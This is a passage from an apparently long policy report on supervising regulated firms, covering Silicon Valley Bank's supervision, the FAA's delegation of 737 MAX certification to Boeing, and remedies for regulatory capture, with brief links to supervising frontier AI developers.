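Weaker rules also contributed. In 2018 the Fed raised the asset threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision at SVB by at least three years. Senior officials worried that supervisors would apply the tougher standards before the bank reached the threshold. The standard liquidity rule for large banks did not cover SVB until December 2022.

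The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reports the counterargument that the general standards for all banks were more likely to catch SVB's problems than the extra rules for large ones. That criticism of the supervisors is fair, because they did not need a new rule to question SVB's bonds. But if the capital rules had counted the losses on those bonds, SVB's capital ratio would have fallen as rates rose, and supervisors would have had far less discretion to wait. In March 2026 the banking agencies proposed changing the exemption that let SVB leave those losses out.

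Tarullo's caution about reviews that cover only failures applies to SVB too. He also warns that hindsight makes decisions that seemed difficult but reasonable at the time look foolish. Reviewers choose which facts to publish and may want to protect or blame particular people. They say little about internal discussions, so outsiders often cannot tell whether an examiner raised a concern and lost the argument.

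These cautions matter most for the interest-rate risk, since supervisors may reasonably have expected rates to rise more slowly. They matter less for the unfinished memorandum, because supervisors had already written that SVB's governance was deficient.

### Forcing a decision

GAO traced some of the delay to the Fed's escalation procedures. These list ten factors for examiners to consider, including the number and seriousness of open findings, but set no threshold for the number and do not define which findings are serious. In March 2024 GAO recommended clearer procedures with measurable criteria. Fed officials had told GAO that specific criteria could limit examiners' discretion when new risks appear, but the Fed agreed to the recommendation. The Fed was still evaluating its procedures in August 2026, according to GAO.

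A deadline is the simplest remedy. The Comptroller's office aims to present a proposed enforcement action within 180 days of starting the examination that led to it. The Fed allows 50 days for certain routine actions but sets no limit for complex ones. Even if the 180 days had started only with the governance letter of May 31, 2022, they would have ended on November 27, more than three months before SVB failed. But officials could act on weak evidence to meet a deadline, or examiners could hold back a finding to keep the 180 days from starting. The Fed also cannot bind state regulators to its deadlines.

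Regulators can also escalate any problem that a bank leaves unfixed for too long. Since August 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has told its examiners to consider enforcement if a bank has not fixed a serious problem by the end of an examination cycle, usually about a year. Examiners who decide against it must explain why in writing. The FDIC later said it planned to make escalation the expected response.

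Automatic enforcement after two years would produce many false alarms. Of the 6,775 findings that the Comptroller's office issued between January 2018 and May 2023, an estimated 72 percent closed within two years. The rule would have caught the remaining 28 percent or so, including technology projects that take a long time. American Banker's *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* reports that examiners were also slow to close findings that banks had already addressed. The FDIC's original version handles false alarms better because a written explanation is much less burdensome than an enforcement action.

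Congress has already created one automatic trigger, called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe measures as a bank's capital falls through set levels. It didn't take effect at SVB because the bank's reported capital stayed high. GAO therefore asked Congress to consider triggers based on other warning signs, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. Congress had not acted by February 2026. Years before SVB failed, Congress had ordered the Fed to create early triggers of this kind for large financial companies by January 2012, but the Fed proposed a rule and never finished it.

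Regulators have reasonable objections. A bank that faces a penalty for running down its cash reserves may refuse to use them in the emergencies they are meant for. If a trigger depends on market prices, traders might push prices down to set it off. FDIC officials noted that the warning signs from the last crisis may not be the right ones to watch for before the next.

False alarms are also likely because few banks fail. Suppose that one of 100 banks is heading for failure, and that a trigger always catches it but also goes off at 10 percent of the others. About ten of the 11 alarms will be false. If each alarm automatically stops a bank from growing, ten sound banks will lend less, and the news could frighten their depositors. If an alarm only requires a senior official to examine the bank and record a decision within a month, officials will carry out ten unnecessary reviews. Early triggers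 should therefore require an official to decide what penalty, if any, to impose.

The Federal Reserve's review suggests a "portfolio entrance exam" for firms that grow quickly and are about to face tougher standards. Rapid growth would be a useful trigger for the exam because it is easy to measure and hard to hide. SVB would have qualified well before February 2021. The exam would have to cover the bank's actual bonds and deposits to avoid repeating the mistake of the 2021 liquidity examination.

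None of this helps much if nobody has to make the decision. Tarullo suggests a process that specifies which officials must review a request to escalate and by what date, so that everyone can see who acted and who did not. He expects it to help only slightly. An official who knows that one person will be blamed for a failure may also escalate too readily.

Consultation can reduce that risk. GAO found that some FDIC managers had changed examiners' conclusions without asking them, and it recommended formal meetings before such changes. SVB's supervisors consulted extensively but had no deadline. A sensible arrangement would require both consultation and a deadline, with one named official making the final decision and giving written reasons. That official would have had to explain in writing the decision in autumn 2021 to postpone SVB's downgrade.

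US regulators have recently moved toward requiring more proof before they act. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office and the FDIC proposed to define an unsafe or unsound practice as generally one that is likely to cause material harm to a bank's finances. Bowman, Barr's successor, has indicated that the Fed follows the same standard. The new definition could push examiners to look at a bank's bonds and deposits before its paperwork. But it also gives them a reason to wait until the harm is easier to prove, and SVB's examiners waited too long for proof even before the change.

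## Letting a company's own engineers do the checks: the FAA and Boeing

Bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors work for the government, but most of the people who check a new American airliner against federal safety standards work for the company that designed it. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft on the FAA's behalf, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

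The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-documented failure of this kind of delegation. Two of the airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing engineers acting for the FAA had asked about these weaknesses years earlier, but nobody passed their questions on to the agency.

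### Why the FAA delegates

Before the FAA approves an airliner's design, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets the standards, and the FAA has to find that it does. The FAA has far fewer engineers than it would need to make all these findings itself, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the product better than an outsider could. Federal law therefore lets the FAA authorize qualified people and organizations to do some of the work. The agency has relied on them for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same.

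The FAA still issues the final certificate and is responsible for it. It also chooses which tasks to delegate. The plan was to delegate the well-understood, low-risk parts of a design so that the agency's own engineers could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety.

US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, and only one passenger died in an accident in that period. Defenders of delegation can cite this record, but many of the flights used airplanes that the FAA had approved under older arrangements. The FAA certified two Boeing airliners, the 787 and the 737 MAX, under its current arrangement and later had to ground both. Two models from one company are not much evidence either, and the House committee did not investigate how delegation worked at other manufacturers.

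### From FAA appointees to a company unit

Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Some were independent consultants and others worked for manufacturers, but each regularly consulted an FAA contact who oversaw the work.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, which it had fully introduced by 2009. The FAA now authorizes a company, which sets up a unit of its own employees to make findings for the agency. Boeing received its authorization in 2009. It chose, paid and managed about 1,500 unit members, and the FAA had little involvement in the individual appointments.

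The FAA wanted to use its staff more efficiently, partly by having its experts answer fewer questions from company engineers. Boeing managers and advisers now stood between the unit members and the agency. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of aviation regulators, later found that Boeing's procedures let unit members contact the FAA's Boeing office only with technical questions about how to show compliance. A unit member who was worried about a design but had no such question had no obvious way to tell the FAA.

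Under the old system, the employees who did the checks also depended on the company for their pay, so the conflict of interest already existed. The new system changed who chose them and whom they talked to. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought that check had disappeared under the new one.

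The FAA can still remove someone who does the job badly, but it rarely does. In one case under the older system, the agency first had concerns about an engineer more than three years before it refused to renew his appointment.

### How MCAS changed

The FAA first approved the 737 in 1967. Boeing developed the MAX, the twelfth new version, to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX's larger engines sat in a different position, which made the airplane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

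MCAS could tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The first version worked only at high speed and only when a second signal showed that the airplane was maneuvering hard. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a version that also worked at low speed, because the MAX would not otherwise have met the FAA's requirements for how an airplane handles near a stall. The low-speed version did not need the second signal and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at a time. It could now act on a false reading soon after takeoff, when the pilots had little height to recover.

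Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic" on the scale aircraft engineers use. The rating assumed that pilots would respond quickly. Federal guidance assumes they will do so within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal standards require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, so a higher rating would probably have forced Boeing to use both sensors.

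Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as critical to safety. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the safety assessment also left out Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. An FAA engineer who read it could not have seen how much depended on those assumptions.

### What reached the FAA

The House committee found several occasions when Boeing staff knew something important about MCAS or a related alert. The last column shows how much of that information reached the FAA before the first crash, as far as the committee could establish.

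| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation. | Nothing, although four unit members learned of the result. |
| June 2013 | Staff decide to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system. A unit member agrees. | There is no evidence that the unit member told the agency about the decision. |
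| December 2015 | A unit member asks whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS. | Nothing about the question. |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful version. Hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. | FAA test pilots know of the redesign. The staff who approve the change to the manual do not. |
| June 2016 | A unit member asks whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing makes minor changes. | Nothing about the question. |
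| 2017 | A unit member knows that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most MAX airplanes. | Nothing until after the first crash. |

According to the minutes, Boeing made the 2013 decision because "there may be a greater certification and training impact" if it emphasized that MCAS was new. The company wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training. A Boeing lawyer later told the committee that those at the meeting had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The minutes show that this agreement applied to internal use, and that Boeing would describe the software externally as an addition to the older system.

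The unit members were often good at spotting problems. Two of them asked about the reliance on one sensor and the repeated activation, which turned out to be central causes of the crashes. But their colleagues persuaded them that the design was acceptable or that it broke no rule. Unit members also had no duty to tell the FAA about a concern, and the House committee acknowledged that not telling the FAA did not violate its rules in every case.

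Davis-Besse's resident inspectors reported the signs of corrosion to their regional office without understanding what they meant. At Boeing, people who understood the danger much better reported it only within the company. A delegated checker therefore needs a duty to report serious doubts to the regulator, even after the company believes it has resolved them. The same would apply to an AI developer's employees who test its models for a regulator.

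### From 28 delegated tasks to 79

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the airplane, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the delegated tasks included the plans for the flight controls and stabilizer, which covered MCAS. The FAA had not originally delegated the safety documents for MCAS.

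A regulator may reasonably delegate more as a project advances and its engineers become comfortable with the design, but only if the design stays roughly the same. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, it did not update the affected certification plans or notify the FAA office that had delegated the work. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports the inspector general's finding that Boeing failed to submit documents on these changes. The office overseeing Boeing learned of the redesign only after the first crash. A rule that automatically returned a task to the FAA after a significant redesign would have helped, provided someone other than the manufacturer could decide what was significant.

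The FAA could also have caught the change without Boeing's help, because its own test pilots knew about it. They flew tests affected by the change but did not tell the office that oversaw Boeing or the one that reviewed pilot training. Nobody at the FAA was in charge of the whole certification. So when Boeing asked to take MCAS out of the manual, the officials who agreed still thought it was the weaker, high-speed version.

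### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that a mechanic had just installed. The sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

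The next morning another crew flew the same airplane out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it and faced confusing warnings. Their manual did not describe the software, and they did not know how the previous crew had dealt with the problem. The airplane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people. A diver also died during the recovery.

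The Ethiopian Airlines plane had no known technical problems before it left Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Soon after takeoff, its left sensor began giving false readings. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died.

Some critics blamed the airlines, and Lion Air did have a poor safety record. Investigators found that photographs offered as proof of its sensor repair showed a different airplane. But the flight's two pilots had more than 9,000 hours on 737s between them. Poor maintenance or an unclear log entry can explain why a particular flight got into trouble, but an airliner should be designed to survive the failure of one small sensor. The FAA was supposed to check for this before approving the plane.

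The FAA let the MAX keep flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash. It grounded the airplane on March 13, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### Forty-five people to oversee 1,500

According to the international review, the FAA's Boeing office in Seattle had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. The inspector general counted 42, including 23 engineers. By either count, there were more than 60 Boeing unit members for each FAA engineer, and the FAA engineers also had their own certification work. Each Boeing airliner program had two technical staff assigned to it, some of them new to the job.

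The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) still counted only 25 FAA engineers and technical project managers for about 1,500 members of Boeing's unit. With so few people, the FAA could repeat only a small part of the unit's work. It had to choose what to check, and it was choosing badly. In 2015 the inspector general had found that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often turned up paperwork errors instead of problems that could cause an accident. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also focused too much on procedure.

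There were also signs that Boeing put pressure on the unit. In a November 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the unit members who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the MAX program told the House committee that they knew about the survey but did not regard pressure as a significant problem. The survey cannot show that pressure changed any finding on MCAS. Still, the government should want to know if more than a third of the people checking designs on its behalf report pressure from their employer, but the committee got the survey from a whistleblower.

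The FAA had earlier evidence of divided loyalties. In December 2015 it settled 13 enforcement cases and investigations against Boeing, some of which involved unit staff who had represented the company's interests instead of the agency's. Boeing agreed to pay $12 million, and up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. It also agreed that the two people in charge of the unit would no longer advocate for the company. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, so another $24 million was a weak deterrent.

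In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors warned that the agency was moving its people from checking designs in advance to auditing them afterward, and that late audits would probably miss unsafe features. They wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company with a lot of money at stake will always make the right finding. The unions described the danger accurately, though they also have an interest in more government jobs.

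### Overruled experts

Hiring more FAA engineers would not have helped if managers ignored them. The House committee found that senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over protection for the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787.

The 787's batteries are another example. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate committee that a colleague had warned managers that the airplane's lithium-ion battery could cause an uncontrolled fire without a fireproof enclosure. The FAA approved the 787 without one. In January 2013, batteries on two of the airplanes overheated, and the agency grounded the whole fleet. Collins said the FAA then required changes that included a steel box vented outside the airplane, as his colleague had proposed.

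In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, completed in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of all the safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. Still, the result is consistent with the cases above. It also complicates the argument for taking work back from manufacturers, since the FAA's managers were under pressure from the same companies.

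### What the reviewers concluded

Reviewers of the MAX broadly agreed that the FAA had not understood MCAS, but they disagreed about how much delegation was to blame.

The Transportation Department's special committee, which reported in January 2020, was the most favorable to the existing system. It thought delegation worked well and should continue, with improvements. The experts it consulted consistently said the MAX would not have been safer if Boeing had applied for approval as an entirely new airplane instead of a modified one. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the easier route had let the company avoid newer standards, including those for the alerts that tell pilots what has gone wrong. The committee did want the FAA to examine more closely how several changes to an old design might affect one another and the crew.

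The international review, published in October 2019, put more emphasis on how little the FAA was involved. The agency had delegated so much that it could not independently judge Boeing's work on MCAS, and its Boeing office might not have had enough experienced engineers even for the tasks it kept. The reviewers wanted the FAA to be more directly involved in critical areas and unit members to be able to speak to its engineers without fear of punishment, but they did not propose ending delegation.

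The Democratic staff who wrote the House committee's report went further. They found that "excessive" delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight, that the structure created inherent conflicts of interest, and that the agency had failed because of capture. The committee's Republican leaders were more cautious. After the Department of Transportation OIG (2020) published a timeline of the certification, they said the FAA had followed its process but based decisions on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to reconsider (AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*).

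In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general gave both sides some support. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but its limitations led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA's guidance did not properly cover new technology in old designs. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were independent enough.

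Having followed its process is a weak defense for the FAA. Two airplanes of a model that had passed every required check crashed within five months, so either the checks were wrong or the people doing them did not know enough.

The special committee is right that ending delegation would not have been enough. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign, but it made no difference, and in the 787 case the FAA's own managers rejected good advice. The FAA also had only 24 engineers in its Boeing office, so it could not have taken over the work of 1,500 people.

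But the FAA's limited involvement was part of how it delegated. The agency had designed the ODA program to reduce contact between its experts and the company's engineers. This saved time, but it also eliminated many of the conversations in which a worried engineer might have mentioned that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that a test pilot had reacted slowly to it. The House committee documented four cases in which ODA unit members kept important information from the FAA, and those cases are better evidence against this form of delegation than the number of tasks delegated. The older system also delegated checks to company engineers, but each engineer reported to an FAA contact, which would have given the agency a better chance of hearing about MCAS.

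### Congress tightens the rules

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which restores parts of the older system. The FAA must approve each unit member individually and assign safety advisers who can supervise unit members and talk to them directly. The law also prohibits the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. This addresses the error in Boeing's rating of MCAS, which depended on a four-second reaction that Boeing's own test had contradicted.

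The act extended whistleblower protection to employees of manufacturers and their suppliers. It also required the FAA to review whether it had enough technical staff, make manufacturers adopt formal safety management systems, and survey its own safety culture every year.

The FAA took longer to carry this out. By December 2021 it had missed the September deadline for the staffing review and had not yet proposed the rule on safety management, which Congress had told it to start work on within 30 days. The FAA's Boeing office was by then investigating further cases of pressure on unit members. The FAA also accepted all 14 recommendations that the inspector general made in February 2021, but two remain open, one to update the rule that governs changes to old designs and one to improve the procedures of the group that had approved removing MCAS from the manual.

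The FAA returned the MAX to service in November 2020. HSToday reports that this time the agency made the findings on Boeing's design changes itself instead of delegating them. But Senate investigators concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced an FAA simulator test of how quickly pilots would respond to an MCAS failure (Senate Commerce Committee). An agency that keeps a task may still depend on the manufacturer for equipment and advice, and the manufacturer can use either to influence the result.

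### The door plug

The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for some Boeing airplanes. Each new airplane needs a certificate confirming that that airplane is safe to operate. Issuing it is the last step in production and is separate from approving the design. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production quality problems, for the 787 in 2022.

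In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Everyone on board survived. Boeing workers had opened the panel during production and put it back without the bolts that hold it in place. The airplane was a few months old, so the FAA, not Boeing, had been responsible for its airworthiness certificate. Neither a government inspector nor a Boeing employee at the end of the line could easily have seen that bolts were missing behind a finished wall.

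The accident is therefore weak evidence against letting Boeing issue the certificates, but much stronger evidence that inspectors need to watch the work as it happens and that the factory must record what its workers remove. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 airplanes a month while Boeing improved its quality control, a penalty that cost the company far more than the 2015 settlement.

An expert panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 act reported its findings the next month in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews, and it made 53 recommendations. It found that Boeing's reorganization of the unit's management had left fewer opportunities to interfere with members or punish them, but that some remained, particularly in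 decisions about pay and in the rankings that determine who is furloughed first. Some unit members doubted that the company's system for reporting safety concerns would protect them from retaliation.

The hardest part of delegation to fix is that the company still sets unit members' salaries, even if the FAA approves every appointment and gives every member a telephone number to call. Engineers may understand without a direct threat that colleagues who cause delays do worse at annual reviews. The FAA could require Boeing to let an independent group decide unit members' pay and furloughs. That would weaken the link between their livelihoods and Boeing's interests without putting all 1,500 on the government payroll.

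### Returning Boeing's authority

The FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorization and then gave back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates in two stages:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The FAA renews Boeing's overall ODA authorization for three years from June 1. |
| September 2025 | Boeing may issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 airplanes, in alternate weeks with the FAA. |
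| July 2026 | Boeing may issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 airplanes. |

When the FAA (2025) announced the first partial return, it said that it had reviewed Boeing's production quality and that its inspectors would have more time to watch critical stages of assembly. That is a sensible use of their time after the door plug blowout. The inspectors would also check whether Boeing employees could report safety problems without fear of retaliation.

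Over eight months, the FAA (2026) had similar findings about production quality in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when FAA inspectors did. The agency therefore concluded that it could safely and fully return the job to Boeing from July 20. It had also been relaxing the limit on MAX production, which reached 47 airplanes a month that summer, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

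Alternating weeks between Boeing's staff and the FAA's was a good idea, and few regulators test a delegate against their own staff this way. Eight months should have been long enough for a difference to appear if Boeing's staff had been letting through ordinary defects that FAA inspectors would have stopped. Both groups were checking the output of the same factories, so a general change in quality would have affected their results about equally.

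The test was much less able to detect rare, dangerous defects. Suppose each side certified 150 airplanes, and one airplane in 1,000 left the factory with a hidden fault as serious as the missing bolts. The chance that Boeing's 150 included any such airplane would be only about 14 percent. Inspectors who missed every such fault would most likely finish with the same record as inspectors who caught them all. And if both groups missed the same kind of fault, as the door plug suggests, their findings would match however many airplanes they checked.

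Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, so they had good reason to be careful. The FAA could have learned more by having both groups inspect some of the same airplanes separately and comparing what each missed. It could still do this on a small random sample, without telling Boeing in advance which airplanes it will choose. That would also show whether standards slip now that the trial is over.

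The comparison provides almost no evidence about the kind of delegation that failed with MCAS. A finished airplane can match its approved design and still be dangerous because the design is bad, as was the case with both airplanes that crashed. Whether Boeing's unit members can now be trusted with design findings depends on whether they tell the FAA about doubts the company would rather settle itself. The FAA could measure some of this, for example by comparing the concerns unit members record inside Boeing with those that reach FAA engineers, and by tracking the careers of people who raise concerns.

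In its 2026 announcement, the FAA described Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company". Two years earlier, the expert panel had found that the company could still punish unit members through their pay. Boeing's overall authorization expires in mid-2028, so the FAA has time to publish what evidence of independence it will require for renewal.

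## Keeping supervisors independent and accountable

Boeing could put pressure on its unit members because it paid them. Government supervisors are not paid by the firms they supervise, but they can still come to favor those firms, and politicians can press them to be lenient. Each danger needs its own protection. Banning supervisors from taking jobs at banks does not stop a president from dismissing the head of their agency, and staff at an agency free from political control may still come to see things as bankers do.

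### Rewards and shared outlook

Researchers distinguish material capture, in which rewards such as a job at the firm sway a supervisor, from cultural capture, in which the supervisor comes to share the firm's outlook. A culturally captured supervisor breaks no ethics rule and believes that the firm is right. The Financial Services Authority's reluctance to challenge the managers of RBS looks more like cultural capture than an exchange of favors.

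The economist Edward Kane gave a well-known account of material capture after many American savings and loan associations, which were mainly mortgage lenders, failed in the 1980s. He argued that supervisors delayed closing insolvent lenders because closures would make the supervisors look incompetent and hurt their chances of a better job. The delay let them leave government before the lenders were closed, while the cost to taxpayers grew.

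Tarullo doubts that this explains much about supervision today. Ordinary examiners could not resist a decision by their agency's leaders to wait, and many may never have wanted a job in industry. Since 1991, inspectors general have had to investigate every bank failure that causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, so an examiner who cares about their reputation has a reason to be strict. A bank may also prefer to hire a rigorous examiner over an obliging one.

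### Do examiners go easy to get hired?

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested the suspicion with career histories. They used profiles from a professional networking site to track about 34,000 people who had worked for a federal or state bank regulator as they moved between government and private jobs from 1988 to 2013. They then counted the most severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, that each federal agency took in each state and year.

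Slightly more examiners left for the private sector when their agency was being strict, whereas fewer should have left if examiners traded leniency for jobs. When enforcement was one standard deviation higher, the share of people leaving regulation that year rose by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, from an average of about 3 percent. The share entering regulation rose by an estimated 1.7 points. The pattern also held when comparing states in the same year, so the national economy does not explain it.

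Lucca and colleagues think the results better fit a different theory, "regulatory schooling". Strict enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable, so people join an agency to learn them and later take jobs at banks that will pay for that knowledge. This could distort regulation too, since officials would gain from making the rules complicated.

The study describes its own test as "admittedly naïve". Totals for thousands of people cannot show whether one examiner did one bank a favor. Banks in trouble might also hire former officials for their contacts, which would produce the same rise in departures. About 60 percent of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, which employs many people who never examine a bank. The study is still good evidence against the idea that leniency is the normal route to a private job, but it did not test cultural capture.

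### Remedies and their costs

Wills lists most of the usual remedies in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. All of them cost something.

| Remedy | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating supervisors between firms | Friendships and a shared outlook | They leave when they know the firm best |
| A cooling-off period before they can work for a firm they supervised | Favors in return for a job | Good people may not join, or may leave sooner |
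| Working away from the firm's offices | Daily contact with its staff | Fewer chance observations and informal talks |
| Horizontal reviews, which examine one question at several firms | Treating one firm's habits as normal | Less depth, and pressure on firms to do everything the same way |
| Overlapping agencies | Capture of the only supervisor | Duplicated work and unclear responsibility |
| Peer review by outside supervisors | Mistakes that a whole team shares | Delay, and time away from the reviewers' own firms |
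| An appointed dissenter | Agreement that nobody has questioned | Colleagues may discount someone whose job is to object |

Under US federal law, former bank examiners must wait a year before taking pay, even as consultants, from a bank they supervised. Wills's list suggests a wait of several years. But bank regulators already struggle to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues estimate that about 88 percent of people who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who joined two decades later. People with graduate degrees stayed about two years less than others, a large difference when the median stay was six years. A longer ban would probably make recruitment harder, and there is only weak evidence that junior staff go easy on banks in return for future jobs. The case for a longer ban is stronger for senior officials, who make the final decisions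 and so have more to offer a future employer.

A bank regulator loses less than a nuclear regulator would by moving supervisors out of a firm's offices. A nuclear plant's resident inspector has to be in the building to see rust on a filter, but most of a bank's records can be read anywhere, and British supervisors mostly work from their own offices. The Comptroller's office planned to move its examiners out of the largest American banks, but in 2017 the new Comptroller, Joseph Otting, dropped the plan because he thought it impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

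The argument for overlapping agencies is that a firm has to spend more to capture two supervisors than one. Fraccaroli, in *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans*, notes that economists had proposed this in theory without testing it. Silicon Valley Bank is a discouraging example, because the Federal Reserve and California's regulator supervised it together and neither forced it to act in time. Two agencies can each assume that the other is dealing with a problem, and they take longer to agree on joint action.

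### Capture risk at the Comptroller's office

The Comptroller's office already used several of these remedies when GAO examined it for *Big bank regulators at risk of influence* (2019). The office had formally declared capture a risk to the whole agency, and it moved the lead examiner at each large bank to a different bank every five years. Staff who had not worked on an examination reviewed its findings before the bank received the final conclusions. The office also checked employees' finances and kept them off work where they had a conflict of interest.

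The OCC's weaknesses were mostly in its records. Examiners and managers did not have to write down important discussions with bankers, even though these could affect whether the agency took action. American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture* reports that the agency also required examination teams to delete drafts of key documents. According to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), the agency had no policy directing managers to check the data that might reveal a conflict of interest when they chose a team to examine a bank.

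Suppose an examiner drafts a finding that a bank is lending recklessly. After speaking to the bank, a manager changes the finding to a request for better paperwork. The manager may have corrected an error or done the bank a favor. If nobody recorded the conversation and the team deleted the draft, a later reviewer will see only the mild finding and have no reason to question it. GAO's report is therefore better evidence that capture could go unnoticed than that it happened.

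GAO made nine recommendations over a bank regulator's objections, according to Reg Report's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019). A confidential note of who took part and what they decided would take a few minutes to write, and keeping drafts takes almost no effort, though full records could make bankers less frank.

A year later GAO found a similar gap at the FDIC. The agency could review a departing examiner's recent work for signs of bias, but it had no process for finding out where departing examiners were going, so it could not easily tell whose work to review (Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture'* (2020)). Asking examiners where they are going, and rechecking the files of those who join a bank they examined, would deter favors without keeping anyone from taking a job. This seems a better first step than a longer ban.

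### Why lax supervision is popular

Most regulators have allies as well as opponents. People who live near a polluting factory want strict environmental inspectors, and workers want strict safety inspectors. But in good times almost nobody wants a strict bank supervisor, because borrowers want loans, insured depositors will get their money back whatever happens, and a crisis seems far away. Tarullo compares this to the public's usual preference for low interest rates until inflation arrives.

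In January 2006, the federal banking agencies proposed guidance on the risks of lending heavily against commercial property, such as offices and shops. Banks and many members of Congress objected. At a hearing that September, members of both parties complained that the agencies would harm economic growth. Within a few years, more than 500 banks had failed, many after heavy losses on commercial property.

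Stricter guidance in 2006 would not have saved all of these banks, since they had already made many of the loans. But the dispute shows the opposition an examiner could face for objecting to profitable lending during a boom. Timothy Long, then the chief bank examiner at the Comptroller's office, said in 2009 that telling people to stop lending at such a time "is hard to do". Pressure also comes from groups other than banks and their allies. More recently, community groups opposed a proposal to require more capital for mortgages with small down payments, because they expected poorer applicants to get fewer loans.

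Politicians also mostly hear complaints that supervisors ask too much, because a bank knows when this happens and can tell a member of Congress. The public usually learns that a supervisor asked too little only after the bank fails.

### Levies and protection from dismissal

Congress has partly shielded bank supervisors from this pressure. The three federal banking agencies fund themselves, partly from charges on banks, so legislators cannot punish an unpopular examination by cutting the next year's budget. Congress also passed laws that limited a president's power to dismiss the leaders of many independent agencies, typically allowing dismissal only for a cause such as neglect of duty, not for a disagreement over policy. Tarullo suggests that one can see these arrangements as a way for Congress to restrict itself after a crisis, knowing that the pressure for lax supervision will return.

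Charging firms for their supervision protects a supervisor from politicians only if the supervisor sets its own budget. The NRC recovers most of its costs from plant owners, but Congress still decides how much it may spend. Fees can also make a supervisor dependent on the firms if they can take their fees to a different regulator, as American banks sometimes can by changing their charters.

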